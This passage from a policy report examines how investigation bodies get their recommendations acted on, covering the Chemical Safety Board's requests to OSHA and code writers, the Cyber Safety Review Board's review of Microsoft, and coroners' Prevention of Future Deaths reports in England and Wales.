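In April 2009 OSHA announced that it would write a comprehensive standard. The CSB added a second recommendation that September, urging OSHA to move quickly. OSHA asked for public comment, held four meetings with interested parties and convened a group of experts. It then had to assemble a panel to consider how the rule would affect small businesses. The CSB's *Rulemaking Watch* lists nine successive target dates for this panel, from April 2011 to October 2016. OSHA never got past this step, and in 2017 it withdrew the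 proposal, citing limited resources and other priorities.

At a CSB meeting in 2013, OSHA's director of enforcement, Thomas Galassi, said the agency "strongly agrees" that a federal regulation was the best course, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The board graded OSHA's response unacceptable that day but kept the request open, because OSHA's comments suggested that it might still act (ISHN's *OSHA gets a failing grade from CSB*). Unlike the FAA, which openly disagreed for years with the NTSB's recommendation on ADS-B In, OSHA agreed with the investigators, but it still produced no regulation.

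OSHA's agenda dates the withdrawal to March 30, 2017. On May 31, dust exploded at Didion Milling's plant in Cambria, Wisconsin, while 19 employees were working the night shift. Five died, and the other 14 were injured.

A timeline published by the Chemical Safety Board lists four fatal dust explosions or series of explosions between the 2006 recommendation and the end of May 2017, which killed 27 people. The missing standard can't be blamed for all 27 deaths. The explosion at Imperial Sugar, which killed 14 of them, came only 15 months after the CSB's recommendation, and OSHA could hardly have written a rule and brought factories into compliance by then. The missing standard is more plausibly to blame for the explosion at Didion, which came ten and a half years after the recommendation, though nobody can know whether the company would have complied.

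In December 2023 the CSB replaced four older requests for a dust standard with a longer and more detailed one. The recommendation made after Imperial Sugar is now graded "Closed—Reconsidered/Superseded", according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). As with the NTSB's request for longer cockpit recordings, the grade doesn't show how long the board has waited. The new request was still open in August 2026, nearly 20 years after the first, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists.

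Every recipient except OSHA carried out the recommendations that followed the Imperial Sugar explosion, according to Safety+Health's *CSB gives status report on recommendations; notes lack of combustible dust standard*. Didion has since installed safeguards against dust explosions and had outside specialists help analyze its hazards. OSHA did carry out a smaller request from the 2006 study, to revise its rules on telling workers about hazardous materials.

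The ICC also tightened its fire code after three accidents in 2011 killed five workers at the Hoeganaes company's iron powder plant in Gallatin, Tennessee. The state and the city had both made the code law, but it was unclear whether companies had to follow the detailed NFPA standards for metal dust that the code cited. The CSB concluded that following them might have prevented two of the accidents, and it asked the ICC to remove the ambiguity. The 2018 edition makes the standards mandatory and requires existing plants to analyze their dust hazards.

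For dust, asking the private code writers again achieved more than asking OSHA. But the fire code depends on each state or city to adopt a recent edition and on local officials to enforce it. OSHA can still punish an employer after an accident. In February 2026, for example, it cited Horizon Biofuels over an explosion that killed three people in Fremont, Nebraska, in July 2025 (OSHA's *US Department of Labor cites Horizon Biofuels for willful, serious safety violations* (2026)).

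### Who writes the code

Before a code-writing association can adopt what investigators recommend, a committee must typically draft the text and vote on it. Associations accredited by the American National Standards Institute, such as ASME, must also seek consensus among the people affected, invite public comments and respond to them, and hear appeals from participants who think the process was unfair.

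The committees need people who understand the equipment, and many of those people work for the companies that will have to follow the code. Their involvement helps produce practical rules that companies will accept, but it also gives the companies a chance to weaken any rule that would be expensive to follow.

The CSB made a costly request of the American Petroleum Institute (API) after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. It had found that the operators were probably tired from working long hours for many days in a row, and that the industry had no guidelines on fatigue. It asked API and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard together that would at least limit hours and days of work. Perhaps because it expected difficulty, the CSB also asked that the committee include scientific experts and members from industry, labor, government,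 and public-interest and environmental groups.

API is a trade association with more than 600 members. Its stated mission is to promote safety and to influence public policy in support of "a strong, viable" American oil and gas industry. In April 2010, in response to the CSB's request, it published its fatigue code, Recommended Practice 755, the first such guidance for the petrochemical industry.

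The changes planned for the second edition show that the first left companies a good deal of discretion. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Safety Spotlight* explains that API agreed the code could be better and invited CSB staff to its revision meetings. The committee changed several statements about what companies "should" do to what they "shall" do, and made it harder to approve the exceptions that carried the greatest risk of fatigue. It also gave the limits on working hours more "flexibility", which may not be an improvement for tired operators. API planned to release the second edition in early 2019, 14 years after the explosion.

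Cost may explain the different results. A builder that gives up gas blows pays for compressed air or nitrogen once, while the plant is being built. A refinery that limits hours during a restart may need more trained operators or a longer shutdown. But with so few cases, other explanations are possible. The NFPA is not a trade association for the power industry, and it was responding to two fatal explosions within eight months.

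### What the CSB's totals count

In about August 2026, the Chemical Safety Board's *RSS Feeds* page showed that the board had issued 1,054 recommendations since it began work, of which 927 (88%) were closed and 127 (12%) were open. In January 2017 the total was 788, with 599 closed and 189 open. The board therefore issued 266 recommendations between those dates, while the number open fell by about a third.

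The CSB's 88% is not comparable to the NTSB's 82%, which includes only changes that were made. The CSB's figure includes recommendations closed for any reason, such as the gas regulation that OSHA refused to write and the dust recommendation that the board replaced.

The totals also do not separate companies, regulators and code writers, so they cannot show which kind of recipient responds best. The *Safety Spotlight* comes with a long table of recommendations to code writers and similar associations, but the table lists only those that the board closed as acceptable. It therefore shows that such recommendations have worked many times, but not how often they fail.

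### The proposal to abolish the board

President Trump's budget for fiscal year 2027 would give the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) no funding. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* presents this as part of a plan to "streamline functions across government". The White House had proposed the same in five earlier budgets, and Congress rejected it each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026).

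An earlier request, issued in the CSB's own name, criticized the board for recommending policies it has "no authority to create or enforce" and argued that the work belonged in agencies that can issue regulations. Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, told The Spokesman-Review that the White House had probably imposed this language on the board.

The complaint would apply to any investigation board, including the NTSB. It is partly fair here, because the CSB spent years asking OSHA for two regulations and got neither. But OSHA could have regulated dust all along, so the investigators' lack of authority did not stop the rule. If the investigators had worked for OSHA, they would also have had to report that their own employer's lack of a standard had contributed to the deaths.

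Congress has so far kept the board running, with $14 million for fiscal year 2026 in a law that Trump signed on January 23. A House draft in May would have cut that to $8 million for 2027 (House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*). The bill that the full committee reported on June 5 restored the $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). Ten days earlier, a chemical tank had failed in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people (Ludwig's *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, 2026). The accident may have made a cut harder to defend, although Congress had protected the board before without such an accident.

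Congress had not passed a full-year budget by the end of November. A stopgap law was keeping the government open until December 11, and lawmakers expected to extend it into February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Such extensions generally continue the previous year's funding, so another would probably keep the CSB running without settling its future.

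The budget request contains no plan for the 127 open recommendations. According to the Chemical Safety Board's website, only a board vote can close one of its recommendations. If the board lost its funding and Congress did not give its job to another agency, the recommendations would stay open, with nobody to read the replies or press for better ones. NFPA 56 and the fire code would survive, because they belong to private associations and to the states and cities that have adopted them. The newest recommendations would be most at risk. In July 2026, after a fire and chemical release at a Bio-Lab site in Conyers, Georgia, the board asked the NFPA to change what its hazardous materials code says about swimming-pool chemicals. The NFPA could still make the changes, but no investigator would check them.

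## The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

Congress has kept the Chemical Safety Board running, but the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a federal panel that investigated major hacks, has had no members since January 2025. The CSRB is the closest American precedent for an AI investigation board. It examined software, could not compel anyone to give it evidence, and had no regulator to enforce its recommendations. Even so, Microsoft told Congress in 2024 that it was acting on every recommendation that applied to the company.

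### Officials and executives on one board

President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022. Rosenzweig (2026) writes in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that it was modeled on the NTSB. However, the NTSB is an independent agency that can issue subpoenas, while the CSRB was an advisory body inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and relied on voluntary cooperation. According to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, it could review only incidents assigned to it by the president, the secretary of homeland security or the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the intrusion at Microsoft.

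Twelve members took part in the Microsoft review. Eight were federal officials from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The other four came from a bank, a think tank, a nonprofit and the telecoms company Verizon.

Critics of this mixture mostly worried about the members who worked for companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that some of them worked for his competitors and that this was "probably a mistake". None of the four outsiders on the Microsoft review worked for a major rival in cloud computing, so members from those firms may have chosen not to take part. But the board's critics wanted a rule, and in 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, complained that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

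The officials had conflicts too. A DHS official chaired the board, and its members included officials from CISA and the White House budget office. Its report assessed federal security programs that those offices had set up or helped to run. Congress had moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of arrangement. The board recommended changes to the government's programs, but it criticized them much more gently than it criticized Microsoft. That may only reflect the facts, since the stolen key was Microsoft's.

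### The verdict on Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They forged login credentials with a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in 2021.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traced technical errors, such as a flaw that let a key meant for consumer accounts open government mailboxes, to decisions by Microsoft's management. Microsoft had stopped replacing its keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, without having an automatic system ready. It also lacked safeguards that Google, Amazon and Oracle had. The State Department discovered the intrusion using activity logs for which Microsoft charged extra. The board concluded that the intrusion "was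 preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

The board also criticized what Microsoft had told its customers. In September 2023 the company published a blog post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, and in November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate. It corrected the post only on March 12, 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board's questions had therefore led to a public correction before it issued any recommendations, since its report is dated eight days later.

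The report makes 25 recommendations:

| Addressee | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in two cases together with other cloud providers | 4 | Publish a plan for security reforms, with dates |
| All cloud providers, in some cases together with agencies or others | 12 | Give customers their activity logs free and keep them for at least six months |
| FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for federal agencies | 4 | Hold special reviews of services already approved |
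| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 2 | Update its catalog of security controls |
| CISA | 1 | Check each year which safeguards the major providers use |
| Large enterprises | 1 | Look for intruders in the companies they acquire |
| Standards bodies | 1 | Revise login standards to allow for attacks by foreign states |

None of the 25 recommendations set a deadline for a reply. The one that came closest to creating a tracking system asked CISA to publish the results of its yearly checks and to state whether any company had refused to provide information.

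It was also hard to judge whether Microsoft had followed some of the recommendations. Anyone can check whether it has published a plan with dates, but another recommendation asked its leaders only to "consider" giving security work priority over new features, so they could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had already begun a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. It expanded the program in January 2024, after Russian hackers broke into its corporate email, and again after the board's report.

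In June 2024 Smith testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for "each and every one of the issues" in the report. He counted 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft and said the company was acting on all of them, along with 18 further objectives of its own. He was less contrite under questioning. When a congressman asked why the State Department had found the intrusion before Microsoft did, Smith answered "that's the way it should work", because no organization can see everything.

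Several of the technical changes match what the board requested. The board wanted providers to keep signing keys in isolated hardware and replace them automatically, and Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had done this for its main login systems. The board had also criticized the company for checking login tokens with many pieces of software. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 one standard piece of software checked 90% of the tokens for the company's own applications.

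The change to logs is harder to credit to the board. Smith testified that Microsoft now kept business customers' logs for six months and provided them free, as the board had recommended. But the company had announced free logging in the summer of 2023, months before the report came out. Members of the committee had complained about the charges for years without success, so the change was probably due more to the intrusion than to Congress or the board.

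Microsoft also changed how it pays its executives. Smith said that cybersecurity would determine one third of the individual performance element of the annual bonus for the 16 most senior people (Miller 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). Security also became part of every employee's performance review.

Only a modest amount of chief executive Satya Nadella's pay depended on security. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, financial results determined 70% of his cash bonus and operational results, including security, determined the other 30%, according to the data site Fintool. If security counted for a third of the operational part, it determined $750,000 of his $7.5 million target bonus. Microsoft scored the operational part at about 152% of its target, but that score combines security with products and culture, so it does not show how well Nadella did on security alone.

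The year before, Nadella had given up much more. He asked the directors to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and they cut it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

### What outsiders could verify

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from Microsoft. In April 2025 it reported that five of the initiative's 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. By July 2026 three had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The totals are modest for a company trying to reassure its customers, which makes them more believable. But Microsoft wrote the objectives and judges its own progress. Its summaries also do not go through the board's recommendations one by one, so an outsider cannot use them to grade each recommendation,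 as the NTSB would.

The reports also contain many exact figures. For example, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 99.97% of the company's user and device pairs have phishing-resistant login protection, a figure that customers have no way to check.

Independent evidence is scarce. Rob Joyce, a board member who represented the National Security Agency, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to fix old systems. But he wrote this in April 2024, within weeks of the report's completion. Smith testified that Microsoft had invited CISA to its headquarters for a detailed technical briefing on the recommendations. The briefing would have given the government a chance to test the company's claims, but customers would have benefited only if CISA published what it learned.

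FedRAMP should have been another check, because federal agencies rely on it to vet cloud services before they use them. ProPublica found that it had approved GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data, despite years of concern about the product's security. Government evaluators reached a troubling verdict on GCC High in late 2024, several months after the board's report. FedRAMP also relies partly on outside assessors, and the company being assessed chooses and pays them.

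### Why Microsoft responded

Public naming is one plausible reason. Microsoft sells security products, and a government report had just described the company's security as worse than that of named competitors. Smith told the committee that about two thirds of the people sitting behind him were trying to sell an alternative to Microsoft.

The NTSB also named Tesla publicly, but Tesla didn't reply. The two companies may have responded differently because of their customers. Microsoft's largest customers are governments and corporations whose security staff read such reports and can raise them when a contract comes up for renewal, while few car buyers read the NTSB's letters.

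Congress also put pressure on the company. Microsoft announced on May 3, 2024 that executive pay would depend partly on security. On May 9, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) asked Smith to testify, so the request did not cause the announcement, although Microsoft may have expected a hearing. The company's directors approved the details on June 12, the day before Smith testified. He said they would normally have decided in July or August, so the hearing seems to have hurried a decision that Microsoft had already made in outline. It also put the company's promises on the record under oath.

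The government is also a large enough customer to make demands of Microsoft, but it may be unable to switch suppliers. Microsoft supplied an estimated 85% of the federal government's productivity software, such as word processors and spreadsheets, according to Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, told Smith that there was "no plan B".

The government's approval of GCC High suggests that Microsoft had little reason to fear losing government business. FedRAMP attached a kind of "buyer beware" notice to the approval, but the approval still helped Microsoft expand government sales worth billions of dollars, according to the ProPublica article quoted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026). The prospect of government sales may even discourage a company from fixing or disclosing a problem. On the morning of the hearing, ProPublica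 reported that Microsoft, for fear of losing government business, had dismissed an employee's warnings about a serious flaw that Russian hackers later exploited.

Purchasing would put more pressure on companies if the government made the board's recommendations a condition of selling to it. The board asked FedRAMP to do this for activity logs by requiring providers to give them to customers at no extra cost. Such a rule would bind any company that wanted federal customers, without an official having to threaten to cancel a contract.

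Most likely, two embarrassing intrusions prompted Microsoft's security work, and the report and the hearing then made it broader and harder to abandon. Publicly naming the company probably mattered more than the government's purchasing power, because the government never showed that it was willing to buy from other vendors.

A board that relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily risks losing that cooperation when it names one of them. Microsoft had answered the CSRB's questions fully, and Smith warned that the next company might not be so willing. Thompson had already addressed this argument in his opening statement, saying that if a company obstructed the board, Congress would speed up proposals to give the board more power. That threat served in place of a subpoena, but only as long as Congress was interested and the board existed.

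### Log4j had no Brad Smith

The board's first report, in July 2022, was about Log4j, a free piece of software that programmers build into their own products to record what those products do. Log4j is maintained largely by volunteers, so the report had no company like Microsoft at its center. In late 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take control of computers running it. Many organizations did not know whether they were using Log4j, because it was built into software they had bought.

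The board made 19 recommendations, some to organizations that use software and others to companies that sell it, open-source developers and government agencies. In many of them, it asked for better habits, such as keeping an accurate inventory of software. These requests were sensible, but no one could accept them on behalf of everyone concerned, and Congress had no single representative to question at a hearing. There appears to be no public count of how many recipients complied, and producing one would be difficult because nobody has a list of them.

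Some recommendations in the Microsoft report have the same weakness. One is for "large enterprises" to check the companies they acquire for intruders. Microsoft can respond to this, but other large enterprises may never have heard of it.

### An empty board

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. A memo described this as part of a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

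The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China that had broken into American telecommunications networks. The inquiry ended with the dismissals, so the phone companies never received any recommendations. Four Democratic senators asked DHS to bring the board back, in a letter published in May 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted DHS to review the board's structure first. By late November 2026 the department had not announced any new members.

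The board is no longer there to follow up on its reports, and no public body appears to have taken over checking whether the 25 recommendations from the Microsoft review were carried out. CISA was the obvious candidate because the board had asked it to make yearly checks, but Rosenzweig writes that the agency has had no permanent head since January 2025.

Microsoft has continued the work without the board, publishing progress reports in April and November 2025 and July 2026, so the work evidently did not depend on government follow-up. But if the company drops an objective or exaggerates its progress, there is no longer a board with inside knowledge to object. This matters because Microsoft corrected its misleading 2023 blog post only after the board kept asking.

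In November 2026 Microsoft's email service failed around the world for most of a day. Microsoft investigated the failure itself and blamed a defect it had introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and the loss of nearly 14% of its capacity, which was already offline. Outages hit the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency in the same week, but no federal agency has published an account that examines all these outages together. The old board might not have done so either, because it could not choose its own cases and none of its three reviews had concerned an accident.

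Members of Congress have proposed two successors. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill for an independent board with subpoena power. The board would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. On November 17 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Markey's board would be more independent of the agencies whose work it might have to criticize. Both bills are in committee and will expire unless Congress passes them by January 3, 2027.

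## Coroners' reports in England and Wales: a duty to reply and a public list of those who do not

Coroners in England and Wales are judges who investigate violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. Anyone who receives a safety warning from a coroner, called a Prevention of Future Deaths report, has 56 days to reply in writing, whether the recipient is a hospital, a government department or a private company. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft set no deadline for replies to its recommendations. Coroners issued 713 Prevention of Future Deaths reports in 2024, and at the end of that year the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, began publishing the names of recipients who had not replied.

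The law requires recipients only to reply, so the reports are a fairly good test of what a duty to reply and publicity can do without an order to act. The test isn't perfect, because many recipients are hospitals that are also overseen by a health regulator.

### What the law requires

A coroner must write a report if an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths and the coroner believes that someone should act to reduce it. The risk need not have contributed to the death under investigation, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs*. Coroners could write such reports from 1980, and a law that took effect in 2013 made this power a duty, as *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* explains.

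The recipient must reply with what it has done or plans to do, including a timetable, or explain why it plans to do nothing. This duty applies to any person or organization that the coroner thinks could reduce the risk, including the bodies that write industry codes, whereas the American 90-day rules for NTSB recommendations bind only federal officials.

Coroners have less say over the remedy than the NTSB does. They can raise a concern but cannot recommend a particular measure. This limit also makes it harder to judge whether an organisation has acted on the concern. If a coroner is worried that a hospital keeps poor records, the hospital could respond with a new computer system or a memo to staff, and there is no specific request to check either against. Durran (2025) complains in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor* that the press regularly gets the coroners' powers wrong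 on this point.

Nobody can punish a recipient for not replying. After sending the report, the coroner can grant an extension but has no other role, and Durran thinks this is right because "coroners are judges, not regulators". In her guidance, she warns coroners that chasing a missing reply would exceed their powers, according to *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) by the law firm Clyde & Co. Coroners may tell the bereaved family and the other recipients that no reply has come, or pass an inadequate reply to a regulator that might find it useful. Clyde & Co finds it hard to reconcile a legal duty with the open admission that nothing happens to those who ignore it, and doubts that families should have to take part in getting an answer.

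### How many recipients reply

The University of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine set up the Preventable Deaths Tracker website, partly because of concern that nobody was properly monitoring the replies. Its software collects the reports from the judiciary's website. The researchers look there for each recipient's reply and check whether it arrived within 56 days.

Anis, Heneghan and colleagues (2021), in *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, used this method on 113 reports about blood-thinning drugs, written between July 2013 and December 2019. Many reports went to several recipients, so the coroners had asked for 181 replies. The researchers found 72 (40%). Of the recipients, 29% had replied on time and 11% late.

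NHS trusts, which run most public hospitals in England, replied more often than average, to 32 of 53 requests. General practices replied to 5 of 14, care homes to 1 of 9, and other private companies to 1 of 4. The last two groups are too small to prove much, but their figures give no sign that businesses take the duty more seriously than public bodies do.

Studies of other kinds of death have also found many replies missing. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* examined coroners' reports on 219 deaths and found published replies from fewer than half the recipients. Among ambulance services, the share of replies published ranged from 35% in London to 67% in Yorkshire and on the south-east coast (Richards, 2024, in *Deaths in the NHS*).

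A recipient with no published reply may still have acted. It may also have sent the coroner or the Chief Coroner's office a letter that never reached the website. Another body may act even when the recipient doesn't reply. After a coroner's report in 2018, the medicines regulator had no published reply, but NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, later assessed a drug that reverses the effects of some blood thinners, and hospitals began to introduce it. Anis and colleagues could not tell whether the coroner's report contributed to this.

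The official figure for missing replies is much lower. As of September 2025, Durran was still waiting for at least one reply to 16 of the 713 reports issued in 2024, or about 2%. Anis and colleagues couldn't find 60% of replies, but the gap between the two figures doesn't show whether, or by how much, the response rate changed. Durran's office asked coroners whether they had received a reply, while the researchers had to rely on the website. Durran also counted reports rather than individual recipients, left out anyone with an extension, and allowed late replies at least several months to arrive. The researchers' figures also cover an earlier period.

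### What the replies contain

Even a complete set of replies would not show how often recipients acted. Between July 2013 and August 2023, coroners wrote 29 reports about maternal deaths and sent them to 53 organizations. Twenty of the organizations had a published reply, and 16 of those 20 described changes, such as new local policies, more training or a commitment to hire staff. Those 16 were 80% of the organizations with a published reply but only 30% of those the coroners had written to. Some of the changes were promises, and nobody has the job of checking whether the organizations kept them.

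A reply that describes action doesn't show that the coroner's report caused it. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's template for replies, a recipient must list what it has done "whether in response to the report or otherwise". A hospital that changed its procedures the week after a death can therefore satisfy the duty by describing those changes.

Some replies barely engage with the coroner's concerns. Baker and colleagues analyzed 210 replies to 214 reports on deaths related to mental health, from 2010 to 2020. As summarized in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, they found that some organizations sent generic answers, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or shifted blame to others.

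The best evidence on what recipients do comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where coroners can recommend specific changes. Since November 2009, organizations there have had three months to reply, and the court publishes their answers. Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, surveyed organizations that had sent a reply and asked what they had really done. Ninety of the 153 they approached took part, and between them these had received 164 recommendations:

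| What the organization did | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 60 | 37% |
| Had already made the change for another reason | 59 | 36% |
| Rejected the recommendation | 45 | 27% |

For nine of the 60 accepted recommendations, the organization had decided to act but was still working out how. The middle group is large partly because almost three years passed, on average, between a death and the coroner's recommendations. That gave organizations time to investigate the death themselves and fix what they found.

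These results probably make the organizations look better than they were, since the organizations were describing their own conduct and the survey left out any that had never replied. Even so, the results don't show that the duty to reply made organizations act more often. An earlier survey by Watterson and colleagues, published in 2008, before the duty existed, found that organizations in Victoria had accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part. The two surveys used different methods, so comparing them could miss a modest improvement but should reveal a large one.

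The duty to reply may still have mattered in some cases. Organizations gave their reasons for accepting 60 recommendations. For 31 of these, they rated it important that a reply was compulsory and would appear online, and for 37 they were concerned about their reputation if they did not act. They cited preventing injury or death for 56, though this is also the answer that reflects best on them.

Organizations also had reasonable grounds for refusing. For 18 of the 45 rejected recommendations, the organization considered the change impractical, and for 16 it thought the recommendation had little to do with its work. Only half of the organizations expected the recommendations they had received to prevent deaths or injuries. A law forcing recipients to comply would have imposed some bad recommendations as well as good ones.

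### Naming those who stay silent

In late 2024, Durran warned that she would publish a list of organizations that had failed to reply, which she called a "badge of dishonour", according to Prager and Smith's *Prevention of Future Death Reports* (2025). The first list appeared on December 31, 2024. Recipients are listed only for failing to reply, whereas Microsoft was named for what investigators thought of its security. A recipient can be removed from the list by replying, even if it refuses to take any action.

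Two law firms counted different numbers of organizations on the list. Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance with prevention of future death* (2025) gives a total of 46, including universities and police forces. Ashfords' *Dodging the 'badge of dishonour'* (2025) gives a total of 37, including 17 in healthcare. Clyde & Co also knew of at least one listed organization that had replied.

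Some of the others replied after Durran named them. Her office now publishes a new list every six months and removes entries when a reply arrives. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) shows how many reports still lacked a reply when the latest list came out on June 30, 2026. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for policy on coroners, and its own prison and probation service is a frequent recipient of their reports, so the table separates the two from everyone else:

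| When replies were due | Reports still listed | Sent to the Ministry of Justice or its prison service | Other reports, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to December 13, 2024 | 25 | 10 | 1.3 |
| December 14, 2024 to June 13, 2025 | 12 | 0 | 2.0 |
| June 14 to December 12, 2025 | 9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| December 13, 2025 to June 14, 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The fall in unanswered reports from 25 to 3 is weaker evidence that naming worked than it first appears. The first period is almost twice as long as the others, and 10 of its 25 reports went to the ministry or its prison service, neither of which appears in any later period. Without those 10, the number of unanswered reports per month rose after the first list and fell clearly only in 2026. The first list has also had the longest time to shrink, so its original monthly figure was higher than the one in the table.

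The ministry may have started replying because the list embarrassed it. But Durran also sent coroners updated contact details for government departments, with the ministry's help, so more reports may have reached someone whose job was to answer them.

Other changes could have shortened the lists too. Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, 8% fewer than the year before, according to *Coroners statistics 2025*. They can also grant extensions, which keep late recipients off the list, and the Chief Coroner's office may have become better at finding lost replies. No list made in the same way exists for the years before 2024. Even the first list may understate how many recipients used not to reply, because Durran had announced it in advance, giving them time to reply and stay off it.

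The fall in missing replies in 2026 is still encouraging, and naming the recipients who do not reply takes almost no effort. It probably prompts some of them to send a letter they would otherwise have forgotten. There is no evidence yet that the letters have become more useful or that more recipients have acted.

### Reports to technology companies

The first list includes Quora, an American company that runs a question-and-answer website. A London coroner sent it a report in May 2024, with a reply due that June. Quora was still on the list two years later. The judiciary may have been slow to update the entry, since the list shows more unanswered reports from 2024 than Durran counted in September 2025. If the entry is correct, Quora had still not replied, despite the legal duty to do so and 18 months of being publicly named.

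A better-known report followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who killed herself in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide on social media. In October 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote to the government and to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He was concerned that children and adults used the same platforms, that the companies did not check users' ages, and that algorithms selected harmful material for children who had not asked for it. He suggested that the government consider regulation and that the companies consider regulating themselves in the meantime.

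The companies had to answer Walker, but they were free to keep their platforms as they were. The government had introduced the Online Safety Bill months before the inquest, and his findings gave its supporters a detailed and widely reported example. The Act, passed in October 2023, put the communications regulator, Ofcom, in charge of enforcing new duties to protect children, and platforms have had to comply with the main duties since July 2025. As with Tesla's recall, the companies were not obliged to act until a regulator had the power to make them.

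### Who checks what happened next

The Ministry of Justice does not monitor what recipients do about individual reports. *Publication alone can't guarantee wider learning from student deaths* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the ministry said in a parliamentary answer on September 18, 2026, that it had no plans for a national strategy on learning from deaths. The government expects bodies with relevant expertise to use the published reports, and gave the example of the Department of Health and Social Care, which tracks reports in its field and alerts regulators to recurring problems.

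That arrangement depends on a sector having such a body, and Roberts points out that universities in England have no close equivalent. Their regulator, the Office for Students, does not regulate them specifically on suicide prevention or investigate individual deaths. If a coroner writes only to the university where a student died, other universities may never hear of the problem. In a letter in August, Roberts asked Durran to encourage coroners to consider sending such reports to a national body as well. Durran replied that each coroner decides who receives a report, but asked permission to share the letter's contents with coroners.

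Healthcare has had the same difficulty, even with a department to follow the reports. Anis and colleagues found that coroners kept raising similar concerns about blood thinners and sent most of these reports to local organizations, although many of the concerns were relevant to the whole country. In *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight studies of reports related to mental health and also found the same concerns recurring year after year. They concluded that the reports identified failures well but that their effect on later deaths was unclear.

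Several groups have asked for more follow-up. The House of Commons Justice Committee suggested giving coroners further powers to pursue replies, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. An advisory panel on deaths in custody wanted the Ministry of Justice to pay for a yearly review of reports on those deaths (IAPDC, 2023). The charity INQUEST, which supports bereaved families, has campaigned for an independent national body to collect recommendations from inquests and inquiries and check what happened to them. It told the Justice Committee that "little to no progress" had been made in following up coroners' concerns (INQUEST, 2024).

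Clyde & Co argues against a major reform on the grounds that only about 2% of the reports from 2024 lacked a full set of replies and that coroners are already too short of money to take on enforcement. The lack of money is a good reason not to give coroners the job. But the 2% figure does not measure what the campaigners want to know, because a report answered with an empty promise counts among the other 98%.

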